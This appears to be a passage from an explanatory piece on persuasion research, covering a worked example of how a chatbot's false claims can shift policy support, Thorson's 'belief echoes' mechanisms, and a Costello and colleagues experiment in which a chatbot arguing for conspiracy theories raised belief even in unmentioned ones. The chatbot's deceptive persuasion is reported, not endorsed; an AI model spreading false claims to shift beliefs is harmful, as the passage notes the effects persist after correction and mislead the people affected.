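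Suppose a conversation with a chatbot raises support for a policy by 12 points, and support stays there after someone corrects the chatbot's false claims. If a version of the conversation without those claims also raises support by 12 points, the false claims did not contribute to the increase. If that version raises support by only 9 points, the false claims added 3 points that the correction did not remove.

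Thorson's doctoral dissertation, also called *Belief Echoes* (2013), suggests two ways this can happen. In the first, the bad feeling that a negative claim produces is stronger than the effect of its correction. In the second, people accept that the claim was false but reason that it makes other bad things about the candidate more likely. Conspiracy theories seem well suited to the second, since a person can accept that one document was fake and still feel that the government must be hiding something.

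In the first conspiracy experiment, bunking also raised belief in theories that the chatbot had never mentioned. After the correction, Costello and colleagues asked participants again only about the theory they had discussed, so participants may have remained slightly more inclined to believe other conspiracy theories.
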